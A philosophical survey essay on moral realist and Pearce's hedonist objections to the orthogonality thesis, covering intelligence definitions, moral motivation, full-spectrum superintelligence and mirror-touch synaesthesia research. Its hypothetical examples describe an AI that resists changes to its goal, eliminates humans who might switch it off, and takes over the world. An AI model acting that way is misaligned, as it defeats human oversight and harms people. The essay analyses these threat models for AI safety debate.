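# Moral Realist and Hedonist Transhumanist Objections to the Orthogonality Thesis

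## The orthogonality thesis and the terms of the dispute

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, which concerns superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. If he is right, a machine could surpass every human scientist and still care only about a project people find pointless, and nobody could infer from its intelligence that it would treat anyone well.

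Some philosophers and transhumanists reject the orthogonality thesis. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. David Pearce, a British transhumanist, is also a philosophical hedonist, meaning he thinks pleasure and pain are what ultimately matter. He argues that a mind that really understood agony would see that it is bad and would act to end it. Moral realists argue that if there are truths about right and wrong, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, as it would discover mathematical truths, and would live by them. The best-known defenders of the thesis are Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A fair amount of the dispute is about what the terms mean.

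### What the thesis is

Bostrom describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a possible artificial agent. He writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and the idea is that an agent's position on one axis does not constrain its position on the other.

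Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is blunter. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he calls the thesis false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and others would need "five planets worth of material" to write down. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. These exceptions give little reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, since a goal such as counting grains of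 sand is neither complicated nor about intelligence.

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded LessWrong, the online forum where much of the dispute took place, treats the thesis as a claim about the whole space of possible minds. It holds that, for a given level of intelligence and a given goal, at least one possible agent has both. A particular design that suits only some goals is therefore no objection to it. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form holds that some possible agent pursues the goal effectively. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, and that its only difficulty is achieving the goal itself. Neither form is a moral claim. Someone who says that a mind could care only about paperclips is not endorsing paperclips, and Yudkowsky denies that the thesis commits anyone to moral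 relativism.

Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but Bostrom notes that engineers who knew how to build one might still find it hard to give it a goal of their choosing, including a humane one.

### Intelligence as instrumental rationality

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. He deliberately leaves out much of what people mean by words like "wise" and "reasonable". To show how much, he borrows a character from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future as anyone does, except that when he plans ahead, he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a Tuesday. He will choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the suffering as much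 as anyone would, yet he goes on planning in the same way.

Parfit thought this preference irrational, and Bostrom takes no side on that. The man could still be superb at planning for what he cares about, which is all that "intelligence" requires in this sense. Bostrom uses such a thin sense because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system could fall short of reason in some richer sense and still be extremely good at changing the world. Critics have complained that the sense is too thin to be called intelligence.

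### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example in this literature is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence of this kind that does everything it can to resist changes to its goal, and that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom suggests that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a mistake when they design its goals. His 2012 paper adds a machine that counts the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi forever.

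According to the encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips serve as the example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip-maximizing machine and because making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, stirs little emotion. This helps the reader see that a goal can be disastrous without being wicked.

Bostrom uses a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, to explain how an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips could cause disaster. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. Almost any agent is better able to achieve its goals if it survives, keeps those goals, becomes more intelligent and acquires resources. The paperclip maximizer therefore has a motive to get rid of humans, even without malice, because they are a physical resource and might try to switch it off. The critics'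 view matters outside philosophy because, if they are right that a superintelligence would come to see that paperclips are not worth this harm, it would stop of its own accord.

### The thief who agrees that theft is wrong

An amoralist is someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. An amoralist named Ruth might sincerely agree that theft is wrong but feel no reluctance or guilt about stealing. If she saw an unguarded wallet, she would think "taking that would be wrong" as flatly as she might think "it's raining", and she would take it if the money would be useful. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person could exist. Their disagreement supplies most of the vocabulary for arguing about superintelligence, and *Moral Motivation* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a good guide to it.

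Moral cognitivism is the view that moral claims express beliefs and can be true or false. For a cognitivist, Ruth's statement "theft is wrong" expresses a belief, just as "Paris is in France" would. Noncognitivists think that calling theft wrong expresses something like disapproval, an attitude that is neither true nor false. They will find Ruth puzzling from the start, because she voices an attitude she seems not to have.

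Moral realism is a stronger view than cognitivism. A realist holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, so theft would still be wrong even if Ruth and everybody else came to approve of it. A cognitivist can reject this. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, for example, thought that moral claims are meant to state truths but are all false. He argued that they presuppose properties that by their nature motivate anyone who perceives them, and he thought the world contains no such properties.

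Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. An internalist will say that Ruth, as described, cannot exist. She may not understand what "wrong" means, or she may only be reporting what other people call wrong, like a criminal who tells the judge he knows he did "wrong" because he hopes for a shorter sentence. Internalists accept that greed can outweigh the motivation, and most allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

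Motivational externalism is the view that a moral judgement motivates an agent only if the agent also has a suitable desire, such as sympathy for the victim or a wish to do what is right. On this view, Ruth lacks a desire that most people have, but her beliefs and her grasp of the word "wrong" are not defective. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists appeal to everyday cases of amoralism, such as psychopaths and depressed people.

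Moral realists disagree about internalism. David Brink and Peter Railton are externalists, while Michael Smith accepts a form of internalism that applies to people insofar as they are rational. So we can't infer from someone's moral realism alone whether they think a superintelligence would be motivated by its moral judgments.

The last term, the is–ought gap, comes from David Hume, who remarked that writers on morals pass without warning from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. It means that no conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows from factual premises alone. Ruth may accept that the wallet belongs to an old man, that he needs the money and that he will weep when he misses it. To conclude that she ought to leave it where it is, she must also accept a premise such as "one ought not to cause people misery", which already contains an ought. In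 Yudkowsky's milder example, someone who sees that the sun is out can infer that it is warm outdoors, but needs a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold, to conclude that they should go out.

The is–ought gap is separate from the dispute about motivation. It concerns whether moral conclusions follow from factual premises. Ruth already accepts the moral conclusion that theft is wrong, and she takes the wallet anyway, so her case is about motivation.

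An externalist can easily imagine a superintelligence with Ruth's psychology, which knows every moral truth and makes paperclips regardless. An internalist will say that it must have some motivation to act on any moral judgement it sincerely makes, but a strong goal can outweigh a weak motivation. Internalism also does not settle whether an intelligent machine must make moral judgements at all. Bostrom relies on this last point when he says that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent might be instrumentally flawless and lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

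The thesis would be contradicted outright by a stronger doctrine, that by the definition of rightness, knowing what is right must motivate any being that knows it. Yudkowsky found no standard name for this doctrine and calls it universalist moral internalism. He adds that most modern internalists do not hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports him on a related point. It says contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea, which Mackie found in Plato, that a grasp of the good would overrule every contrary inclination.

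### What a critic may be claiming

People who say that a superintelligence "would know better" can mean things of very different strength.

Some critics claim that every superintelligence would be good, because intelligence by itself would correct whatever goal its makers gave it. This claim directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and it would be false if even one superintelligent paperclip maximizer were possible. Yudkowsky calls such claims "inevitablist", and one of his examples is the belief that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on that goal, reject it as stupid and pursue the good of all sapient life instead. When Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on LessWrong, he said he was arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality".

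Others, including Pearce, mean that a superintelligence that fully understood conscious experience would be good. Pearce uses the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that surpasses humans both in formal reasoning and in understanding conscious experience, including every first-person point of view. Someone who holds this position can grant that a clever machine that doesn't understand what pain is like might make paperclips forever, but will deny that it is superintelligent in the full sense. Bostrom's thesis, which uses a thin notion of intelligence, and Pearce's claim could then both be true. The dispute is then about whether understanding suffering brings concern about it, and whether a machine could be supremely capable without that understanding.

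Still others mean only that the superintelligences people build would probably be good. A defender of this claim can accept everything Bostrom says about possible agents, because builders do not pick at random from the space of possible minds. Armstrong distinguishes agents that could exist from agents that we could build, and he observes that the first AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and goals. We cannot infer from the thesis how likely that team is to succeed. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers exaggerate the chance of hostile AI when they move from the possibility of clever agents with bad goals to the expectation that intelligence and motivation will have almost nothing to do with each other. Evidence about real systems matters a great deal to a forecast about the superintelligences people will build,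 but much less to the claim that no superintelligence could be bad.

### Chronology

The dispute developed over about thirty years. Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, predicted that nanotechnology and genetic engineering would remove suffering from the living world, and he has since campaigned for using biotechnology to do this, which he calls the abolitionist project. He and Bostrom, later two of the main opponents in the dispute, founded the World Transhumanist Association together in 1998, according to the EA Forum's entry on Pearce. Bostrom's paperclip example followed in 2003. In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Bostrom's statement of the thesis appeared in May 2012, and in the same year Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argued that genetically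 enhanced humans would become full-spectrum superintelligences. Armstrong published his defence of the thesis in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. Also in 2013, on LessWrong, Jonatas Müller (2013), in *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, argued against Bostrom from moral realism and from the unreality of personal identity, and answered a series of sceptical commenters. Moral realists later revived the argument that intelligence would bring moral knowledge and that moral knowledge would bring good conduct. Pearce was still defending the abolition of suffering when Ludwig Raal interviewed him in 2025.

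## Full-spectrum superintelligence: the claim that understanding suffering means caring about it

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce predicts kindness only from full-spectrum minds, and he doubts that digital computers will ever feel anything. He writes that a machine without feelings might convert the world's matter into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible, or into its opposite, "dolorium", without understanding what it was doing. He calls such machines zombies, the philosophical term for something that behaves like a conscious being but has no experiences. His 2024 slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, put large language models such as ChatGPT in the same class.

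Pearce claims that a full-spectrum superintelligence "does care in virtue of its full-spectrum representational capacities", though he admits that benevolence and intelligence look at first like unrelated concepts. He thinks it would weigh every sentient being impartially and would find a special fondness for humans as parochial as a fondness for Aryans. In his view, it might rebuild you as a "blissful smart angel" but could not wantonly hurt you.

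### Six criteria

Pearce regards "intelligence" as a folk concept and says that anyone who defines it is partly stipulating its meaning. He describes his own list of requirements for full-spectrum superintelligence as provisional and not exhaustive.

Pearce's argument begins with phenomenal binding, the joining of separately processed features, such as colour, shape and motion, into one unified experience. He holds that a mind needs binding to run a live simulation of its surroundings, and that it could not act intelligently without that simulation. He points to people whose binding partly fails after brain damage. Some can see only one object at a time, and others cannot see motion. Whether a digital computer could bind anything is a separate dispute.

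The second criterion is a self or its functional equivalent. Pearce thinks the intelligence must belong to somebody, even if that somebody is unified only for a moment. He thinks a personal computer has no such self, and describes it as a collection of separate algorithms and an operating system.

The third is perspective-taking, the ability to work out what others think and feel, including nested thoughts such as "he believes that she hopes that they fear". Pearce credits this skill with much of our species' success and complains that IQ tests leave it out. In his undated slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he rejects the idea that empathy is only the personality trait of agreeableness. He argues that it belongs to intelligence because following other people's thoughts through five or six layers is hard mental work.

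The fourth is a way to tell the important from the trivial. Pearce contrasts calendrical prodigies, who can give the weekday for any date, with Grigori Perelman, the mathematician who proved the Poincaré conjecture. Both have exceptional abilities, but only Perelman used his on something that matters. Pearce adds that what matters is "hugely contentious".

The fifth is the ability to reason and solve problems within many kinds of experience, such as dreaming, echolocation and psychedelic states, as well as ordinary waking life. To show why he counts this as intelligence, Pearce imagines a community of rationalists who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that makes him see. He is sure he has found something important, and sighted readers know he is right, but he has no words for it and sounds mad to his friends. Better logic wouldn't help them, because they have never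 had the experience they would be reasoning about.

The sixth is the kind of formal reasoning that IQ tests reward, which includes following rules, matching patterns, doing mathematics and handling language, but not social understanding. Pearce's term for this is "autistic". He considers it indispensable for science and for ending ageing and disease, but not enough by itself. It is the only one of the six he is confident faster computers will improve.

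### From representing agony to ending it

Pearce spreads his argument for benevolence over several parts of the essay. Put together, it has four steps.

1. Experiences are objective features of the world. Your toothache is as real as the mass of an electron, although only you feel it.
2. A superintelligence cannot be ignorant of such a feature, any more than it could be ignorant of the second law of thermodynamics.
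3. Nobody has adequately represented an agony without representing how awful it is.
4. Whoever adequately represents that awfulness is moved to end it.

If all four are true, a full-spectrum superintelligence will try to stop all the agony it can. Pearce hopes for this because he wants to abolish suffering.

The first step is the least controversial. Pearce provisionally assumes that mental states are physical states. If they are, a complete science has to explain them, and many people who reject his conclusion agree. But this step only establishes that pains exist. A paperclip maximizer could accept that, as it accepts that electrons exist, without changing its goal.

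The second step depends on what "ignorant" means. A physicist can know the electron's mass precisely without having that mass. If pains are objective features in the same way, as Pearce's comparison with the electron suggests, she should be able to know all about somebody's pain without having it. Pearce will answer that experience is the exception, because people blind from birth can learn everything in the textbooks about light and still not know what red looks like. Even if he is right about that, the electron comparison doesn't support his case, and he needs a separate argument that suffering can't be understood unless it is felt.

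Pearce describes an idealised mind that grasps every first-person perspective, which is close to omniscience, but a machine could be dangerous with far less understanding. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, a blog post sympathetic to Pearce, imagines an AI that designs nanotechnology and takes over the world without ever suspecting that the people in it are conscious. It models them only as far as it needs to predict them. The post grants that people who work on AI safety are right to worry about this, and objects only when they treat it as all that intelligence could be.

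For the third step, Pearce considers the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" and doubts that it makes sense. He seems to be right about people who speak of their own agony, except for the rare patients who say that their pain doesn't bother them. He then extends the point to other people's agony, arguing that a superintelligence that supposes your agony doesn't matter has failed to represent your point of view. But the sentence "she is in agony, and it doesn't matter to me" does make sense. It is a horrible thing to say, and people have often acted on it.

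### The sociopath who knows and does not care

Pearce himself raises what looks like a clear counterexample. Some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care.

Pearce replies that they don't really know, because representation comes in degrees. Someone can represent a mind's formal properties, such as what it believes and how it will react, without representing what it is like to be that mind. Sociopaths are good at the first and poor at the second, and Pearce thinks the rest of us are only somewhat better at the second. He calls our failure to take in other people's points of view "an epistemic limitation", and he suspects that by our descendants' standards we are all "quasi-sociopaths", taken in by the illusion that the world centres on ourselves. On this account, cruelty is a kind of factual mistake that a better mind would not make.

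The torturer is a harder case than the sociopath, because he needs to understand suffering to do his job. A skilled torturer knows where it hurts most, when fear will work better than pain, and when the prisoner is about to break. Pearce concedes in his slides that partial and selective empathy makes for superior interrogators and torturers. He concludes that imperfect empathy is dangerous but perfect empathy would be safe.

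As far as anyone can tell from human cases, an interrogator gets better at hurting a prisoner as his picture of the prisoner becomes more accurate. Pearce has to hold that this effect reverses somewhere near the top of the scale, so that an interrogator with a perfectly accurate picture would stop. The only reason he gives is that this interrogator would feel the prisoner's pain as his own. But feeling someone's pain as your own is different from having a more accurate picture of it, and the difference becomes clear when we ask how pain motivates action.

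### The hand in the fire

Pearce answers the is–ought objection with the example of a hand in a fire. You pull your hand out without first trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". He argues that the experience already contains its own "ought", which he spells "I-ought-not-to-be-in-this-dreadful-state". By extension, he says, "perhaps" a full-spectrum superintelligence would act in the same way to end all the suffering it could ever reach.

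The example is slightly flawed, because the spinal cord starts to pull the hand back before the pain reaches awareness. But Pearce could have used a slower case, such as a toothache that sends someone to the dentist, to show that people in severe pain don't need a moral theory to want it to stop.

The problem is the phrase "by extension". My pain moves my hand because my nerves connect the two, but they don't connect your burn to my hand. If I see your hand in the fire, I may pull it out, as most people would, but something else has to move me to do it, such as sympathy, habit, fear of blame or a belief that I ought to help. Pearce's example leaves all of this out. At most, he has shown that agony contains an "ought" for the person in agony. It doesn't follow from "I ought not to be in this state" that "you ought to get me out of it", and this is roughly the gap Hume pointed out.

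A superintelligence could represent suffering accurately without acting to relieve it. Suppose it represents a burn victim so faithfully that some part of it feels the burn. That part will want the pain to stop. Whether the superintelligence does anything about it depends on how its designers, or its own past decisions, have connected that part to the part that chooses actions. The accuracy of the representation doesn't determine this connection, so the superintelligence could treat the burn only as information about how the victim will behave.

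G Gordon Worley III made a similar point in 2019, in a comment on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a blog reprint of this part of Pearce's essay. He objected that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would model others as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it models itself. Without that assumption, Worley saw no reason to expect empathy. The blog's author largely conceded the point. He replied that an unfeeling AI could take over the world, but that it would not count as full-spectrum because it would not understand every subjective point of view.

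Pearce accepts that caring about one's own pain does not guarantee caring about everyone's. He warns against inferring that because each individual seeks happiness, each seeks happiness for all, and gives Genghis Khan as a counterexample. He expects impartial understanding to close this gap. In 2013 he defended this differently, with the example of Jane, who is out drinking with friends. She knows that tomorrow she will strongly wish she had stopped, but she gives in to tonight's weaker wish for another drink because it is more vivid. Most of us would call that irrational. Pearce said that Jane makes the same error when she orders a burger. The cow's wish not to have its throat cut was much stronger than her wish for the burger, but she acted on her own because it was more immediate to her.

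This is a better argument than the hand in the fire, because tomorrow's headache doesn't directly move Jane's muscles tonight either, yet we expect her to take it into account. Anyone who thinks that prudence is rational and kindness optional has to explain the difference. The usual explanation is that tomorrow's headache will be hers and the cow's death won't be, but Pearce thinks this distinction between selves is itself part of the illusion. Someone might also side with Bostrom and say that even Jane's neglect of tomorrow is not a failure of intelligence in the thin sense, just as indifference to future Tuesdays was not in Parfit's case. On either reply, understanding the cow's fear is not enough to change what Jane does. Pearce needs a further principle, that a rational agent satisfies the stronger preference whoever has it, which a paperclip maximizer has not accepted.

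### What counts as important

The fourth criterion requires a superintelligence to be able to tell the important from the trivial. This can mean two things, and the difference matters a good deal.

Saying that an intelligent agent knows what is important may mean only that it doesn't waste effort. A chess player, for example, has to see which threat to answer. A paperclip maximizer easily meets this standard, since it must know that a steel mill is important to its goal and a sonnet isn't.

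Pearce also wants a criterion of significance that is the same for every species. He says that nature supplies one in the pleasure–pain axis, the scale from agony to bliss, which he calls "the world's inbuilt metric of significance". Combined with the fourth criterion, this means that a full-spectrum superintelligence must measure importance by pleasure and pain. A mind that knew everything about agony and still considered paperclips more important would not qualify, however good it was at everything else. Nobody could then produce a counterexample, since any mind that didn't care about suffering would be disqualified for not caring. Pearce comes close to writing the conclusion into the definition when he says that one possible criterion of full-spectrum superintelligence is that it spreads supremely valuable experiences across the cosmos.

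Pearce can define his own term, and he warns that his list is provisional. The definition also isn't arbitrary, since most people would feel that someone who spent a lifetime counting blades of grass was missing something, even if the counting was flawless. But we can't predict what a powerful machine will do from a definition. If we reserve the word "superintelligence" for minds that care about suffering, we will need another word for a machine that outwits everybody and doesn't care, and we will have the same reason to worry about it.

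Pearce's fourth criterion is only a stipulation unless he can show that pleasure and pain are the measure of importance for any mind that understands them. His reason is that anyone in agony can tell directly that it matters. This repeats the third step of the argument and has the same problem, because it doesn't show that the agony matters to anyone who isn't in it.

### The curable paperclip enthusiast

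In a 2013 exchange with Yudkowsky, Pearce tried to show that a mind that understood itself could not remain devoted to paperclips. He began with the human case. We know roughly how to make a person value paperclips above everything else, he said, whether by imprinting, as Konrad Lorenz did with his goslings, by electrodes in the brain's reward centres, or by conditioning and indoctrination. The resulting person would not only calculate how to get more paperclips but also feel that they were sublime.

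Pearce went on to argue that if this man is intelligent and wants to fill the world with paperclips, he will end up learning some neuroscience. He will find out that paperclips seem precious to him only because the limbic system, the brain's emotional centres, sends signals to the parts of his cortex that represent paperclips. If those connections were cut, or if he were given drugs that block dopamine and the brain's opioid receptors, a paperclip would seem to him just a piece of bent wire. The value he saw in paperclips came from his own pleasure and pain. On Pearce's account, agony and bliss don't get their value from any outside object, so the man can't dismiss the badness of agony in the way he can dismiss the value of paperclips.

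Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximizer, as he conceives it, predicts how many paperclips each action will lead to and takes the action that leads to the most. It has no pleasure that became attached to paperclips by accident, so it has no such attachment to recognize as arbitrary. Pearce's argument would apply, at best, to minds built rather like ours.

It is doubtful that understanding alone would change the goals even of Pearce's paperclip enthusiast. In the story, surgery or drugs cure him, not his knowledge of neuroscience. Learning where a feeling comes from doesn't usually end it. A father who reads that hormones contributed to his love for his daughter still loves her, and he would be appalled at the offer of a pill to stop. The enthusiast has the same reason to refuse treatment. Becoming indifferent to paperclips would be a disaster by his own standards, so he would guard against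 it as any agent guards its goals.

The argument also proves more than Pearce wants. He writes that the same reward and punishment pathways underlie even our loftiest pursuits, so compassion must depend on them too. If those pathways were blocked, we would presumably stop caring about a stranger's suffering, just as the enthusiast would stop caring about paperclips. My own agony needs no outside object to be awful, but my concern for your agony does have one, namely you. If the enthusiast ought to give up paperclips on learning that their value was a projection from his limbic system, it is hard to see why I shouldn't give up caring about you on the same grounds.

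### Mirror-touch synaesthesia

Pearce gives one real-world example of a mind in which understanding another's pain goes with feeling it. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see somebody else touched. Pearce writes that such a person, seeing you cut yourself, is liable to feel a stab of pain as acutely as you do, and that the condition makes deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible". He takes it as a hint of what a full-spectrum superintelligence would be like, and proposes that we might engineer ourselves to have something similar.

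The condition is real but uncommon. Banissy and colleagues put it at 1.6 per cent, though their sample was students, not the general population. The rate may also vary by place. Li, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample*, found more reports of mirror-touch among 298 people in China than in comparable Western samples who saw the same stimuli. Mirrored pain, which is closer to what Pearce describes, seems to be much more common. *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* gives an incidence of about 30 per cent, based on work by Osborn and Derbyshire. If feeling some of another person's pain made people incapable of hostility, this would be true of nearly a third of the population, which does not appear to be the case. Pearce could reply that their mirrored pain is too faint to count.

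He describes mirror-touch synaesthetes in his slides as "hyper-empathetic" and cites Banissy and Ward (2007), who compared ten of them with people without synaesthesia. In a timed task, the synaesthetes were faster at naming where a touch had landed when it matched their synaesthetic sensation, and worse than the others when it didn't. The evidence for greater empathy was weaker. The two groups did not differ in total score on the Empathy Quotient, a self-rated questionnaire, though the synaesthetes scored higher on one subscale, emotional reactivity, with a mean of 17.2 against 13.56.

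Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues tested the claim on a larger group in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (2016). They recruited online, through two University of Cambridge websites, synaesthesia associations and other researchers, and excluded anyone with a history of head injury, serious psychiatric illness or relevant drug use. The sample was 46 people with mirror-touch, 36 with grapheme-colour synaesthesia (who see letters or numbers in particular colours) and 46 without synaesthesia, matched for age and sex. Not everyone completed every test. The Empathy Quotient scores were as follows.

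| Mean score | Mirror-touch | Grapheme-colour | No synaesthesia | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 43.33 | 40.50 | 47.67 | not significant (p = .16) |
| Cognitive empathy | 15.10 | 15.45 | 16.04 | not significant (p = .83) |
| Emotional reactivity | 12.55 | 11.41 | 13.98 | not significant (p = .14) |
| Social skills | 6.45 | 7.07 | 8.24 | significant (p = .037) |

The advantage in emotional reactivity that Banissy and Ward had found did not reappear. The mirror-touch group scored slightly below the people without synaesthesia on every self-report measure, although only the gap in social skills was statistically significant. Participants also took two tests that did not rely on self-report. In one, they looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling. In the other, they identified emotions in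 faces. The groups did not differ significantly on either test.

The study has weaknesses. The volunteers selected themselves, and their mirror-touch was self-reported. Only 23 of the mirror-touch group took the eyes test and 25 the faces test, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also found that 41 of the 135 people who reported mirror-touch, about 30 per cent, reported an autism diagnosis. That proportion is surely inflated, because one of the recruiting websites belonged to an autism research centre. Still, the sample is much larger than the one Pearce cites, and the results don't support the idea that people who feel others' touch are unusually empathetic.

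Neither study measured how kindly anyone behaves, so neither tested Pearce's claim that mirror-touch synaesthetes can't be deliberately unfriendly. Pearce could also dismiss the data, because he allows that "primitive" (human) mirror-touch synaesthetes have cognitive limitations that stop them acting for the good of all, and he says a superintelligence would not have these limitations. But if human cases are too primitive to be evidence against his claim, he can't use them to support it either, and they are his only example.

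Mirror-touch may not be a form of understanding. Baron-Cohen and colleagues sent the mirror-touch group short films of somebody touching a person's face or neck, or an object such as a fan, a lamp or a loudspeaker. Some participants reported sensations when they watched objects being touched. These objects feel nothing, so the sensations could not have come from understanding how they felt. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a review of the research, describes two explanations, which may both be true. One is that seeing a touch sets off too much activity in the parts of the brain that register touch, which would make the sensation a side effect. The other is that these people have an unusual sense of the boundary between self and other, and so attribute other people's sensations to themselves, which would be a mistake because the touch landed on somebody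 else. Pearce, who thinks the boundary is an illusion, might welcome the second explanation, but his case would then rest on the argument about separate selves, and the synaesthesia would only illustrate it.

Sharing a pain also doesn't determine what someone will do about it. Pearce quotes a mirror-touch synaesthete called Alice, who can't understand how anyone enjoys bloodthirsty films when she cannot even look at them. Looking away is the easiest way for her to stop the feeling. A superintelligence that felt every agony as its own could switch off the part of itself that does the feeling and leave the suffering in place, just as someone who pulls a hand out of a fire leaves the fire burning. Pearce could reply that a mind that shut out other people's pain would no longer be full-spectrum. That is true by his definition, but it doesn't give the mind a reason to stay full-spectrum.

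## The expectation that superintelligence would end suffering

Pearce also argues that nearly all sentient beings are already trying to be happy, and that more intelligence would make them better at succeeding. The argument grew out of the abolitionist project, his programme of using biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life.

### Why happiness doesn't last

Pearce thinks people rarely stay happy for long because of how we evolved. He thinks feedback mechanisms in the brain, which he calls the hedonic treadmill, keep pulling each of us back towards a fairly stable level of well-being, our hedonic set-point. Someone who is delighted by a promotion wants another one a year later. In his view, evolution could just as easily have produced brains capable of lifelong bliss, but anxious, jealous and dissatisfied ancestors left more descendants than contented ones.

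He infers from suicide rates, the prevalence of depression and the Easterlin paradox (the finding that a country's average happiness does not keep rising as it gets richer) that people are no happier on average than their Palaeolithic ancestors. Nobody measured how happy Palaeolithic people were, so this is a guess. But his project needs only the weaker claim that people have different happiness set-points and that genes account for part of the difference.

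If that is right, changing the genes should raise the set-point. Parents could choose among embryos or have them edited, and adults might later alter their own genes. Pearce expects much of the change to come from parents' choices, since few would pick a child prone to depression. One of his examples is the gene SCN9A. Some mutations in it remove the ability to feel pain, and a milder variant dulls pain. He admits that genes interact in ways that complicate this. Mice with extra copies of a gene that helps build the NR2B receptor learn faster but also seem more sensitive to pain. A person given the same change might want the low-pain variant of SCN9A to compensate, and each correction could require another.

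The project covers wild animals too. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (2026), Pearce proposes using gene drives to raise pain thresholds, limit fertility and turn predators into herbivores. Gene drives are genetic elements that pass to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so they can spread through a population even if they don't help the animals survive. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his online writing, he concedes that removing predators alone would cause herbivore numbers to explode and increase suffering, so fertility control would also be needed.

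### Gradients of bliss

An obvious objection to ending suffering is that pain is useful. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation, feels almost no pain or anxiety, and she has sometimes noticed that she was burning herself only from the smell. A species whose members all had this condition would be in danger.

Pearce answers that we could raise the whole scale of experience while keeping the signals that pain now provides. He compares a set-point to a thermostat, which works whether someone sets it high or low. In his *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, he imagines that human experience now runs from −10 through a neutral zero to +10, and that our descendants might live between +70 and +100. There, touching a hot stove might take someone from 95 down to 72. That would still feel better than the best moment of anyone's life today, but the drop would prompt them to move their hand. Pearce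 calls this life animated by "information-sensitive gradients of bliss".

Pearce argues that an agent can act intelligently at any point on the scale from misery to bliss, as long as its feelings respond to events. Someone who is always miserable can still tell a bad day from a worse one and act on the difference. Pearce thinks uniform bliss or uniform despair would make intelligent action impossible, because nothing would seem better or worse than anything else.

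It is less clear that a drop from wonderful to very good would move anyone as urgently as a burn does. People put up with a slightly worse meal but not with a hand on a hot stove, and this seems to have a lot to do with how awful the burn feels. Pearce could reply that his imagined range is 30 points wide and ours only 20, so the drop could be larger than any we know. He also suggests that "smart" prostheses could do some of what pain does without any feeling. Nobody has built a nervous system like this, so we don't know whether a drop in pleasure would be enough.

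### From seeking happiness to abolishing suffering

Pearce's prediction about superintelligence starts from the claim that every sentient biological agent has a pleasure–pain axis and prefers one end of it. He defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of environments. A more intelligent sentient being will therefore be better at finding happiness and avoiding misery, insofar as those are its goals. He calls happiness the "attractor" towards which rational sentience is heading.

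The theory behind this expectation is psychological hedonism, the view that a desire for pleasure or an aversion to suffering motivates every choice. Pearce quotes Pascal, who thought that even people who hang themselves are seeking happiness. Pearce doesn't fully accept the theory, which he calls "simplistic as it stands" and plagued by anomalies and circularities. He thinks a weak version with plenty of exceptions is enough, because happiness is at least one of our usual goals and we often pursue it under other names.

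This argument uses a notion of intelligence very close to Bostrom's and doesn't need the richer one that Pearce defends elsewhere, so it does not contradict the orthogonality thesis. According to this argument, animals with nervous systems like ours happen to share a goal, and intelligence would help them reach it. Greater intelligence would make a paperclip maximizer that feels no pleasure or pain better at making paperclips.

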